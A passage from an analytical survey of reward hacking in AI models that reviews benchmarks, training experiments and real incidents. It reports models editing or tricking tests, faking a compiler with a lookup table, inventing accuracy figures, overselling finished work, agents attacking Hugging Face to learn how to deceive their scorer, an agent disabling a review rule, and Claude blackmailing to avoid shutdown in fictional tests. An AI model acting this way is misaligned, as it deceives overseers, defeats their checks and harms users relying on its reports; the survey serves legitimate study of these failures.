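Qi and colleagues chose environments because they rewarded gaming. Their experiment can therefore show that a lot of rewarded gaming is enough to cause serious misbehaviour in a capable model, but it can't show how often ordinary training causes it.

The evidence that the flaws caused the behavior depends on which model the trained one is compared with. The starting model had less reinforcement learning, so the difference between the two could be partly due to the extra training rather than the flaws. Anthropic's released models make that explanation less likely, because they also had extensive reinforcement learning and did not behave comparably. Golechha and colleagues used the cleanest control, a model given the same training with the loopholes closed.

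Ordinary training contains flaws too, but fewer of them. ITmedia reports that Anthropic reviewed the environments it was using in production and found problems in more than 10%, including broken tasks and wrong settings as well as opportunities for gaming. Misbehaviour might not fall in proportion to the number of flawed environments. Pan's agents changed abruptly at a certain size, and a model's behaviour might also change abruptly once gaming had been rewarded often enough. Or a majority of sound environments might keep the model from learning to game.

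The o3 checkpoints were trained in a way closer to ordinary practice. Højmark and colleagues didn't design the training to reward gaming, but the model's tendency to side with the grader still increased. They studied the model before any safety training, so its released successors may behave differently. Anthropic concludes from its own experiment that substantial gaming during training may teach a model to take long series of potentially harmful steps to complete a task, and adds that misalignment can have other causes.

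## What tests across models show

Users and outside researchers rarely see a model's training, but they can test the finished model. They give several models the same tasks, leave open a way to score without doing the work, and count how often each model uses it. The results depend heavily on what the testers count as gaming.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made two existing sets of programming tasks impossible. LiveCodeBench contains self-contained problems, and SWE-bench contains real bugs in open-source projects. In both, a program grades the model's code by running tests on it. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In one problem, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test passes only 3. In a second version, they kept the original test and added a contradictory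 one, so the same input has to give two different answers.

The models were instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. A model could pass only by disobeying these instructions, so its pass rate measures how often it gamed the tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the eight models, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered value.

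Models often edited the test. But GPT-5 once wrote a type of object that is treated as equal to any text, so that one error code matched two different expected values. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a program count the test's calls and give a different answer on the second one.

The rates depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, which is their main weakness. GPT-5 gamed 92% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks under a looser prompt that still told it not to edit the tests, but only 1% under the strictest prompt, which told it to stop if a test was wrong. Performance on the original tasks did not differ significantly between prompts, so those scores alone would not have revealed the change.

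### Tasks with an honest route and a shortcut

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks they could complete honestly: processing data, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing damaged records. A program checked the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, such as reading the grader's files, changing the code that measures performance or skipping required steps.

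In one run, o3 had to pick out certain entries from a 50-megabyte log. It found an index file meant for the grader and copied the answers in two steps. Doing the task honestly takes about eight. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, asked to train and evaluate a small model, read the checking script and saw that the script never opened the trained model. It handed in an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

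Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%). DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial text training as R1-Zero, had an exploit rate of 0.6% (0.1% to 2.6%). The two models differ in their later training, which relied mainly on imitating example answers for V3 and on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero.

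This comparison is consistent with the training experiments, in which models learned to game their performance measures through reinforcement learning. It controls for more than any other comparison of these models, but it covers only one pair, and Thaman points out that the two models differ in all of their later training.

Small samples are the benchmark's main weakness. A model that showed no exploits could still have a true exploit rate of up to 1.3%. Some of the rates for individual kinds of task also look too precise for the sample size. Each model had ten six-step tasks of each kind, plus 35 longer chains of tasks across all four kinds. Even if every chain belonged to one kind, a single exploit would make up more than 1% of that kind's results, yet DeepSeek-V3's rate for data processing is 0.4%.

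### Hidden tests for large programs

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programs to write from scratch, from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether it can join tables and group rows, and a hidden test may need both in one query. The measure of gaming is the gap

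$$\Delta = \text{pass rate on visible tests} - \text{pass rate on hidden tests}$$

The agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several openly available models. Nearly all scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was 43 to 48 percentage points.

The OpenAI agent produced the clearest exploit. It was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up the answers in that table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

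Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately without building the structure the features needed to share. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues accept that the agent that wrote it was not deliberately gaming the tests. The gap between visible and hidden results therefore reflects both gaming and poor work. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points. Some agents had lacked a reason to make the features work together, and others apparently couldn't do it.

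### Agents that search for an existing fix

The Qwen agent described earlier copied fixes from a project's history during training. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating*, looked for the same behaviour in finished models, using 20 tasks from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. To leave the agents no fixes to copy, Gui deleted later versions from each project's history and blocked the network. The agents could only read files and propose a fix.

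An attempt to find the answer counted as gaming even though it couldn't succeed. The mildest kind was looking in the Git history for later versions of the code. Searching Git's internal storage for deleted versions was more serious, as was searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

All eight models in the main comparison made attempts, some more often than others. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made attempts on nine of the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM. Kimi K2.7 Code had only one recorded attempt on those tasks, for listing installed packages to repair a build problem, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8, tested separately as a baseline, had only that same entry recorded across all 20 tasks.

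Gui gives no overall rate for each model and did not test the GPT series. The definition is also broad, since an engineer might look through a machine's installed libraries for good reasons. Still, the attempts show that removing the answers doesn't stop models from looking for them.

Models may score much higher when they can still find the answers. In June 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor analysed runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repository tasks. According to Gui, Cursor reported that one leading model had retrieved an existing fix in most of its successful solutions, and that its score fell substantially once Cursor blocked access to the project history and the web. Cursor is a vendor, and a model judged which solutions were copied. The drop in score doesn't depend on that judgement, but losing web access could also have hindered legitimate work.

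### Twenty current models

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of models' behaviour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on reward hacking and gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The range is wide:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
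| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch.

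*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scorer, reached its goal in a way that undermined the goal, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

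A single rate doesn't show whether a model tends to delete a colleague's file or alter a score, which are different faults. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the judgements. The company developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks. iAfrica reports that Nvidia's models were among the worst on reward hacking, and that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

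### Why the rates can't be compared

It would be a mistake to conclude from 76% for GPT-5 and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI has almost solved the problem. A measured rate is roughly a product of three probabilities:

$$\text{rate} = P(\text{finds a loophole}) \times P(\text{uses it} \mid \text{finds it}) \times P(\text{tester counts it} \mid \text{uses it})$$

To exploit a flawed test, a model has to find the loophole, be willing to use it, and make the exploit work. The tests differ in all three, so their results don't measure willingness alone. In ImpossibleBench, the failing test points to the loophole, while in Thaman's log task o3 had to come across the index file. ImpossibleBench counts only exploits that work. Gui counts only failed attempts, because no attempt could succeed in that set-up.

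| Test | What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing a test that contradicts the specification | 1% to 92% for GPT-5 alone, depending on the tasks and the prompt |
| Thaman | Any of six kinds of exploit in the run's record | 0% to 13.9% across 13 models on the standard tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and hidden tests | 43 to 48 points for Claude Opus 4.6 |
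| Gui | Any attempt to find the existing fix | No overall rate |
| Gray Swan | Cheating in a run, including crossed boundaries | 0.8% to 62.8% across 20 models |

Claude Opus 4.5 gamed none of Thaman's standard tasks and only 1.2% of a harder set. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a report by METR, an evaluation organisation, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game tasks in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of a different test. Because the tests differed, we can't tell from these figures whether the newer model was more prone to gaming or METR's tasks prompted more of it.

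Measured rates of gaming also depend on how well it is detected. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a model acting as judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous gaming. Zhong and colleagues tested their judges on runs known to involve gaming. The judges caught 86% to 89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. At the SWE-bench detection rates, a true gaming rate of 54% would be measured as 23% to 35%. Asking the models whether they cheated is not a reliable alternative. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it.

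### Capability and the frequency of gaming

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally game more, while Zhao and colleagues conclude that weaker models do. They disagree partly because they count gaming differently.

ImpossibleBench counts only successful gaming, so a model that tries to game the tests but often fails can look honest. Suppose a weak model tries to game 80% of tasks and succeeds half the time, while a strong one tries 60% and succeeds nine times in ten. Their rates are 40% and 54%, so the strong model looks worse even though it tries less often. SpecBench has the opposite bias. Almost every model passes nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between visible and hidden pass rates is close to 100 minus the hidden pass rate. A model that is worse at programming therefore gets a larger gap almost automatically, even if it does no gaming.

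Thaman's benchmark avoids most of this by scoring exploits separately from success. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. Across all 13 models, completion and exploit rates were only weakly correlated, at about 0.26. Training seems to matter more. Among each of the four developers' models, those that relied most on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploit rates than the others. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 gamed the tests less than the older and less capable Sonnet 3.7, so a developer can apparently improve a model without raising its exploit rate.

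EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* separates models' ability to cheat from their willingness more directly. The researchers trained two openly available models on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt asked for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. A test that never asked for exploits would have shown this gap but missed that the models were equally able to cheat.

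Capability limits how elaborate a model's gaming can be. Pan's larger agents found loopholes that the smaller ones missed, and a weak programmer couldn't have built the fake compiler. But a capable model may still use crude methods. Claude Opus 4.1 gamed the contradictory SWE-bench tasks nearly as often as GPT-5. When the Claude models gamed these tasks, they mainly edited the tests, doing so more than 79% of the time, while GPT-5 and o3 used four different methods, each more than 14% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that the next model will game more often, but should expect it to be able to exploit flaws that the current one can't.

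### When the honest route is hard or closed

Some of the highest rates of exploitation come from tasks that a model can't complete honestly. Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than they are. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 never won a normal game and hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs, while the earlier o1-preview attempted this in 36% of 123 runs. These results don't include games in which the same models faced an opponent they could beat, so they can't show how much the hopeless position contributed to the hacking.

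Models don't always game impossible tasks. GPT-5 gamed only 2.9% of one set. It also matters whether the model has an acceptable way to give up. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's gaming rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

On tasks that were merely hard, Gui found that models usually started with honest work and looked for the fix once they were stuck, and that more models tended to look for it on harder problems. The order within a run is better evidence than the comparison between tasks, because Gui chose only hard tasks. Difficulty here also means that a model's score varied between attempts, so a task that every model always failed would have counted as easy.

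Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, that models gamed the impossible versions of originally easier tasks more often. None of the impossible versions could be passed honestly, but models had to understand less code to cheat on those made from easier tasks, which probably explains the result.

Thaman came closest to a controlled comparison. The hard versions of the tasks had more data, tighter limits and extra decoys, but allowed the same exploits. None of the 13 models used exploits less often on the hard versions, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes complex enough.

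The hard versions were also longer, which offers a simpler explanation. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. If a model with standard rate $p$ were equally likely to start gaming at every call, its rate on the hard version would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^{23/12}$$

| Model | Standard version | Expected from length alone | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
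| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.9% |

Length alone would account for the whole increase for the models that gamed most, but not for those that rarely gamed, whose rates come from a handful of cases. The calculation is rough because it applies the same medians to every model.

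Length explains another of Thaman's results less well. In chains of linked tasks, gaming rose sharply at the fifth task and then levelled off. The fifth task is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself, so uncertainty about success may encourage gaming more than the effort required does. But each model ran only five chains of each length.

To settle the question, a tester would need three versions of the same task, in which the honest route is easy, hard or impossible. The loophole, the number of steps and the time limit would have to be the same in all three. Half the runs should offer an accepted way to report failure. The tester should record both failed and successful attempts, and should also ask each model directly to find the loophole, to learn whether it can. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,100 runs of each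 version. At the \$5 to \$50 per run that Thaman reports, comparing two versions would cost between \$11,000 and \$110,000 for each model.

### Models that recognise the test

All these tests are a guide to ordinary work only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working on one of Gui's Linux tasks, wrote that it was in "a benchmark setup", reasoned that people who build benchmarks sometimes leave the fix in the project's files, and then searched for the fix. According to MIRI, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. In such cases recognising the test leads to gaming, so the measured rate of gaming may be higher than the rate in ordinary work, where there is no answer key to look for.

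Recognising a test for cheating can also lower the rate at which a model cheats, because the model might expect the grader to reward honesty. The late version of o3 usually behaved well for this reason in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues.

This could even reverse a ranking. Suppose one model games 20% of tasks that it takes for real work and 2% of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises nine tests in ten. Its measured rate is

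$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%$$

A model that games tasks only when it doesn't recognise them as tests could rank above a model that games 5% of all tasks, even if the first model games 20% of tasks in real use. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops models from memorising them, but an invented office with a conveniently placed scoring file may still look like a test.

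## What has been observed in real training, evaluation and use

The cases below come from training a product, measuring what a model can do, and everyday programming. Researchers built the tests in the previous section to catch models gaming a measure, but nobody set out to produce gaming in these cases.

### From a boat race to goblins

In the best-known early case, from 2016, an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its designers wanted it to race but rewarded it with the game's own points. The boat sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of completing the course, as MIRI describes it, and anyone who watched it play could see the problem.

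MIRI also mentions a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball. A person judged whether it had succeeded, and the claw learned to hover in front of the ball so that it seemed to be holding it. The boat's designers had rewarded the wrong quantity, whereas here the rule was sensible but the grader's check was faulty.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more recent case, which took months to explain. The company's models came to fill their answers with mentions of goblins, gremlins and other creatures. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI wanted to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. The measure was a reward signal meant to encourage that style, but OpenAI didn't know that it gave particularly high rewards to metaphors about creatures.

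After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, which did not seem alarming at the time. The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger, and this time OpenAI noticed that the mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions were about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

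Some of this came from the personality's prompt, which told the model to be playful. To check whether the reward also contributed, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher. During training, mentions of goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread when it trained models on text that earlier models had written, some of which mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to reduce mentions of goblins.

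OpenAI does not describe a training run with only the faulty reward removed, so this isn't a controlled experiment. The comparison of rewards is still good evidence because it holds the task fixed. A slight bias in the reward was enough once training had applied it to many answers, and the model didn't need to reason about a grader or find a clever exploit. A reviewer reading the answers one at a time would have had no reason to object, because one mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless.

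### Cheating in capability tests

In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that recent models were gaming its tasks, and it tried adding various instructions to a prompt to stop this. MIRI reproduces the results:

| Instruction added to the prompt | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
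| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the result | 70% |

The full wording of the last instruction suggests that the task was to speed up the training of machine learning models. The designer wanted a real improvement, but the model could get a good score without one.

All five rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 runs per prompt. If there were 20, the drop from 80% to 70% is a difference of two runs, and the rise to 95% is a difference of three. The table is therefore weak evidence that any instruction helped or backfired, but none came close to stopping the gaming. The strictest prompt that Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 worked far better, but it also told the model what to do instead of cheating.

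A year later, gaming left METR unable to put a reliable figure on a model's ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers, depending on what it did with the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon (95% confidence interval) |
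|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR wanted to know which tasks Sol could complete within the rules, but it measured whether the submitted work passed. In one task, Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

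None of the three treatments gives the figure METR wanted. Counting a run with cheating as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have completed the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving such runs out left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating runs count as failures, 80% if they count as successes and 50% if they are left out. The rate it would have achieved without cheating could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

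METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. It instead relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### Agents that wanted to understand their scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted records of the agents' work.

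The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can exploit a particular security flaw in a program. An agent proves that it succeeded by submitting a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents were usually the ones that began to look for ways to cheat.

The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without exploiting the intended flaws. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by another route, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared their findings on a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, hoping Hugging Face would have information about other ExploitGym runs. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed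 mainly interested in understanding the scorer and less in stealing answers.

The agents' behavior fits this explanation. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little interest in a legitimate solution. Their activity against Hugging Face also declined when the attack produced little that would help them trick the scorer, although many of their runs were ending at about the same time.

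The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained their flags, so they spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that did not exist. The late version of o3 in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues had also acted on what it believed about its grader. A designer who asks only what the real measure rewards could miss behaviour like this.

The textbook's model of an agent that maximises its own score explains only part of the incident. The measure accounts for what the agents were looking for, but not for why some were willing to sacrifice their own scores to find it. These agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others on the message board. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers".

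### Ordinary coding work

Everyday use often has no formal grader, and the clearest sign of a failure is that the user objects. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents on real projects. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes where a programmer corrected the agent or pushed back, and to sort them into types that can overlap.

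| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38% |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported the state of its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% |
| Ran a command or tool incorrectly | 3% |

Misreporting is the type most likely to come from gaming. The agent says a feature works, and the programmer replies that it doesn't. An agent could learn to do this in training if graders rewarded it for sounding finished, but it could also be mistaken. The cause could not be inferred from the log in 48% of these episodes.

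According to MIRI, the research organisation Transluce looked for two more specific behaviours in August 2026: agents overselling, or giving a false impression of success, and agents weakening the checks on their own work. Transluce studied 8,600 sessions and found severe cases of each in just under 2% of those from a public dataset. In one case, an agent removed the rule that another person had to approve its code, merged the code into the main project and then put the rule back.

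Transluce's percentages are shares of all sessions, so they can't be compared with those from Tang and colleagues, which are shares of the episodes that drew an objection. The two studies also aren't independent, because both use *SWE-chat*, a dataset of sessions from open-source developers.

### Do systems fail first where the measure is gameable?

The cases might suggest that systems fail first wherever a measure can be gamed. Whether this is true depends on whether "first" means earliest in training, most often, or by the route the optimiser can reach most easily.

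If the claim means earliest in training, the experiments described earlier are mostly evidence against it. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the true reward rose before it fell, and the Qwen agent began to restore its access to published fixes only late in training. A possible reason comes from the model of training that Shang and colleagues analysed. If a system solves a task honestly in 10% of its attempts and exploits a flaw in 0.01%, and both earn the same reward, the initial push towards the honest solution is 1,000 times as strong. Gaming comes first when the starting system is more likely to find the exploit than the honest solution. For example, a boat that steers almost at random will probably hit a power-up long before it completes a race.

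The sessions studied by Tang and colleagues show how little anyone can conclude from ordinary use about how often gaming is the cause of an episode. If every violated constraint and every false report were a habit learned from a flawed reward, gaming would account for about 55% of the episodes, after allowing for overlap between the two. If none of them were, the share could be close to zero. The logs don't contain enough information to narrow this range.

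Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per 1,000 user messages fell by roughly eight a month. Among the remaining episodes, the shares of violated constraints and false reports grew, while those of faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code, which is easy to test, more than it rewards obeying constraints and reporting honestly. If so, the flaw is in what the measure leaves out, and it could produce this pattern without anyone exploiting it. A type of failure can also become less common while its share grows. If the total number of episodes halves while one type's share rises from 30% to 40%, that type has become a third rarer.

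When a task has a known loophole, gaming can be by far the most common failure, as it was in METR's 2025 test. How often gaming occurs therefore depends on how often a system works under a measure it can game.

The claim is strongest if "first" means easiest to reach, but it then risks being true by definition. MIRI calls it "almost tautologically true" that training strengthens gaming that succeeds. To test the claim, researchers have to estimate how easy a loophole is to reach before seeing whether the system uses it. For the log task that o3 gamed, they can count the steps on the honest and dishonest routes, but in many cases the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no honest route.

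Agents do not always exploit an open loophole. GPT-5, for example, rarely gamed one set of impossible tasks. What an agent finds easiest also depends on what it believes about the grader. The Hugging Face attackers' beliefs about the grader led them into an enormously difficult project that the real scorer did not require.

### Failures under a sound measure

Many failures do not come from gaming the measure. In 41% of the misdiagnoses that Tang and colleagues recorded, the agent had acted before it knew enough about the project. For example, some agents blamed a cache for a build failure whose cause was in a particular file. An agent that does this would score badly on any sensible measure, so a better measure would not explain or remove the mistake.

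In another kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, a system learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the goal in training. In a new situation, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong thing, like the cleaner that learned to head for dark patches. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran skilfully past it to the end.

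Rohin Shah and colleagues described a similar result the same year. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new partner even though it was losing points.

The reward was correct in both experiments. One can tell misgeneralisation from gaming by scoring the behaviour with the original measure. The boat in CoastRunners, which is gaming its measure, collects plenty of points as it circles, whereas the agent that misgeneralises and runs past the coin earns nothing. The coin agent needed more varied training levels rather than a different reward.

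In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported on models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. According to MIRI, the models identified scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and performed much worse on unfamiliar scans.

Suppose a classifier takes this shortcut and recognises only which hospital a scan came from. Two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 40% of patients have pneumonia at the first and 2% at the second. Given one scan with pneumonia and one without, the classifier would pick the one with pneumonia about 79% of the time, because the sick patient usually comes from the first hospital. If both scans came from a single new hospital, it would be right only half the time.

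| System | Result on the original measure | Does it do what the designer wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Boat circling for power-ups | High | No |
| Agent running past the moved coin | Low | No |
| X-ray classifier at the two original hospitals | High | Only in part |
| X-ray classifier at a new hospital | No better than guessing | No |

MIRI counts the X-ray models as a case of reward hacking. That makes sense if the measure includes the set of scans used to score them, because the mix of hospitals let the models score well without reading the lungs. But if the measure is only the scoring rule, the rule was sound and the models misgeneralised from a narrow sample. The second description fits better, since the rule rewarded correct diagnoses and those are what a hospital wants. Either way, the remedy is to test on scans from other hospitals.

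### Misbehaviour from pretraining

Some failures may begin before a system has earned any reward. In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations. Training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such acts, or other training might have generalised badly. The third was that the safety training had gaps, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, its initial training on a huge amount of text.

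The researchers concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for the misbehavior. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, while in the tests the model had tools and a job to do. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the test's story had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model was continuing a dramatic story in a way it had learned from science fiction.

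To test the idea, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model, which had only been through pretraining, on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The model misbehaved less in the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. With a larger collection that also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

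The fact that good stories reduced the blackmail doesn't prove what caused it, because they might also counteract a habit that came from bad rewards. The evidence from reinforcement learning is more direct. If faulty rewards had caused the blackmail, more reinforcement learning should have made the model's behaviour worse, but it improved during that stage, even without the stories.

The finding applies to the blackmail tests and does not rule out other causes of dangerous behavior elsewhere. For example, the model that Anthropic deliberately trained in environments that rewarded gaming did behave dangerously. But the finding does mean that a developer could fix every flaw in the rewards and still have a model that blackmails people.

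### Which cases come to light

Case reports can't show how common gaming is, because people find and publish some kinds far more readily than others. Suppose there are 100 striking cases and 900 subtle ones. Developers detect 80% of the striking cases and 5% of the subtle ones, then publish 50% of the striking cases they find and 20% of the subtle ones. Readers then see 40 striking cases and 9 subtle ones.

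Detection can depend a lot on luck. The goblins might have gone unnoticed for longer if a researcher hadn't come across a few and asked for a check. Even conspicuous behaviour can be missed. MIRI reports that OpenAI's models misused one of the company's internal systems for over two months during training, and that OpenAI found out only when the system crashed.

Monitoring by other AI models helps, but measuring how much a monitor misses requires a set of runs for which the right answers are already known. METR (2025) noted that no such public set existed for realistic agent tasks and released 10,919 labelled records of agents' work to help fill that gap.

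Studies of real use also have limits. Tang and colleagues could count a failure only if the programmer complained about it in the conversation, so they missed bugs that programmers fixed without comment. Programmers are likely to complain when an agent ignores an explicit order, which may partly explain why violated constraints rank first in their table. In Transluce's study, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user had written detailed rules about code review that agents could break.

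Heavy users can also see more misbehaviour than most people do. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that its author's habits probably make misbehaviour more common and more visible, because he often gives agents very difficult work that is hard to check and lets them run on their own for a long time.

Developers can also make a problem harder to see while trying to fix it. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios like the blackmail tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests, but not on separate checks it had not been trained for. The blackmail rate alone would have made the model seem much safer than it was.

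A fall in reported cases may not mean that models are behaving better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR says it could become more worried, since they may have learned to evade detection. Telling whether a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't normally get before release.

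## Auditing a measure before it is optimised

Developers found most of the gaming described so far only after training or testing a system. Recent audits of well-known AI benchmarks found so many flaws that a designer should expect any unaudited measure to have some.

### What audits have found

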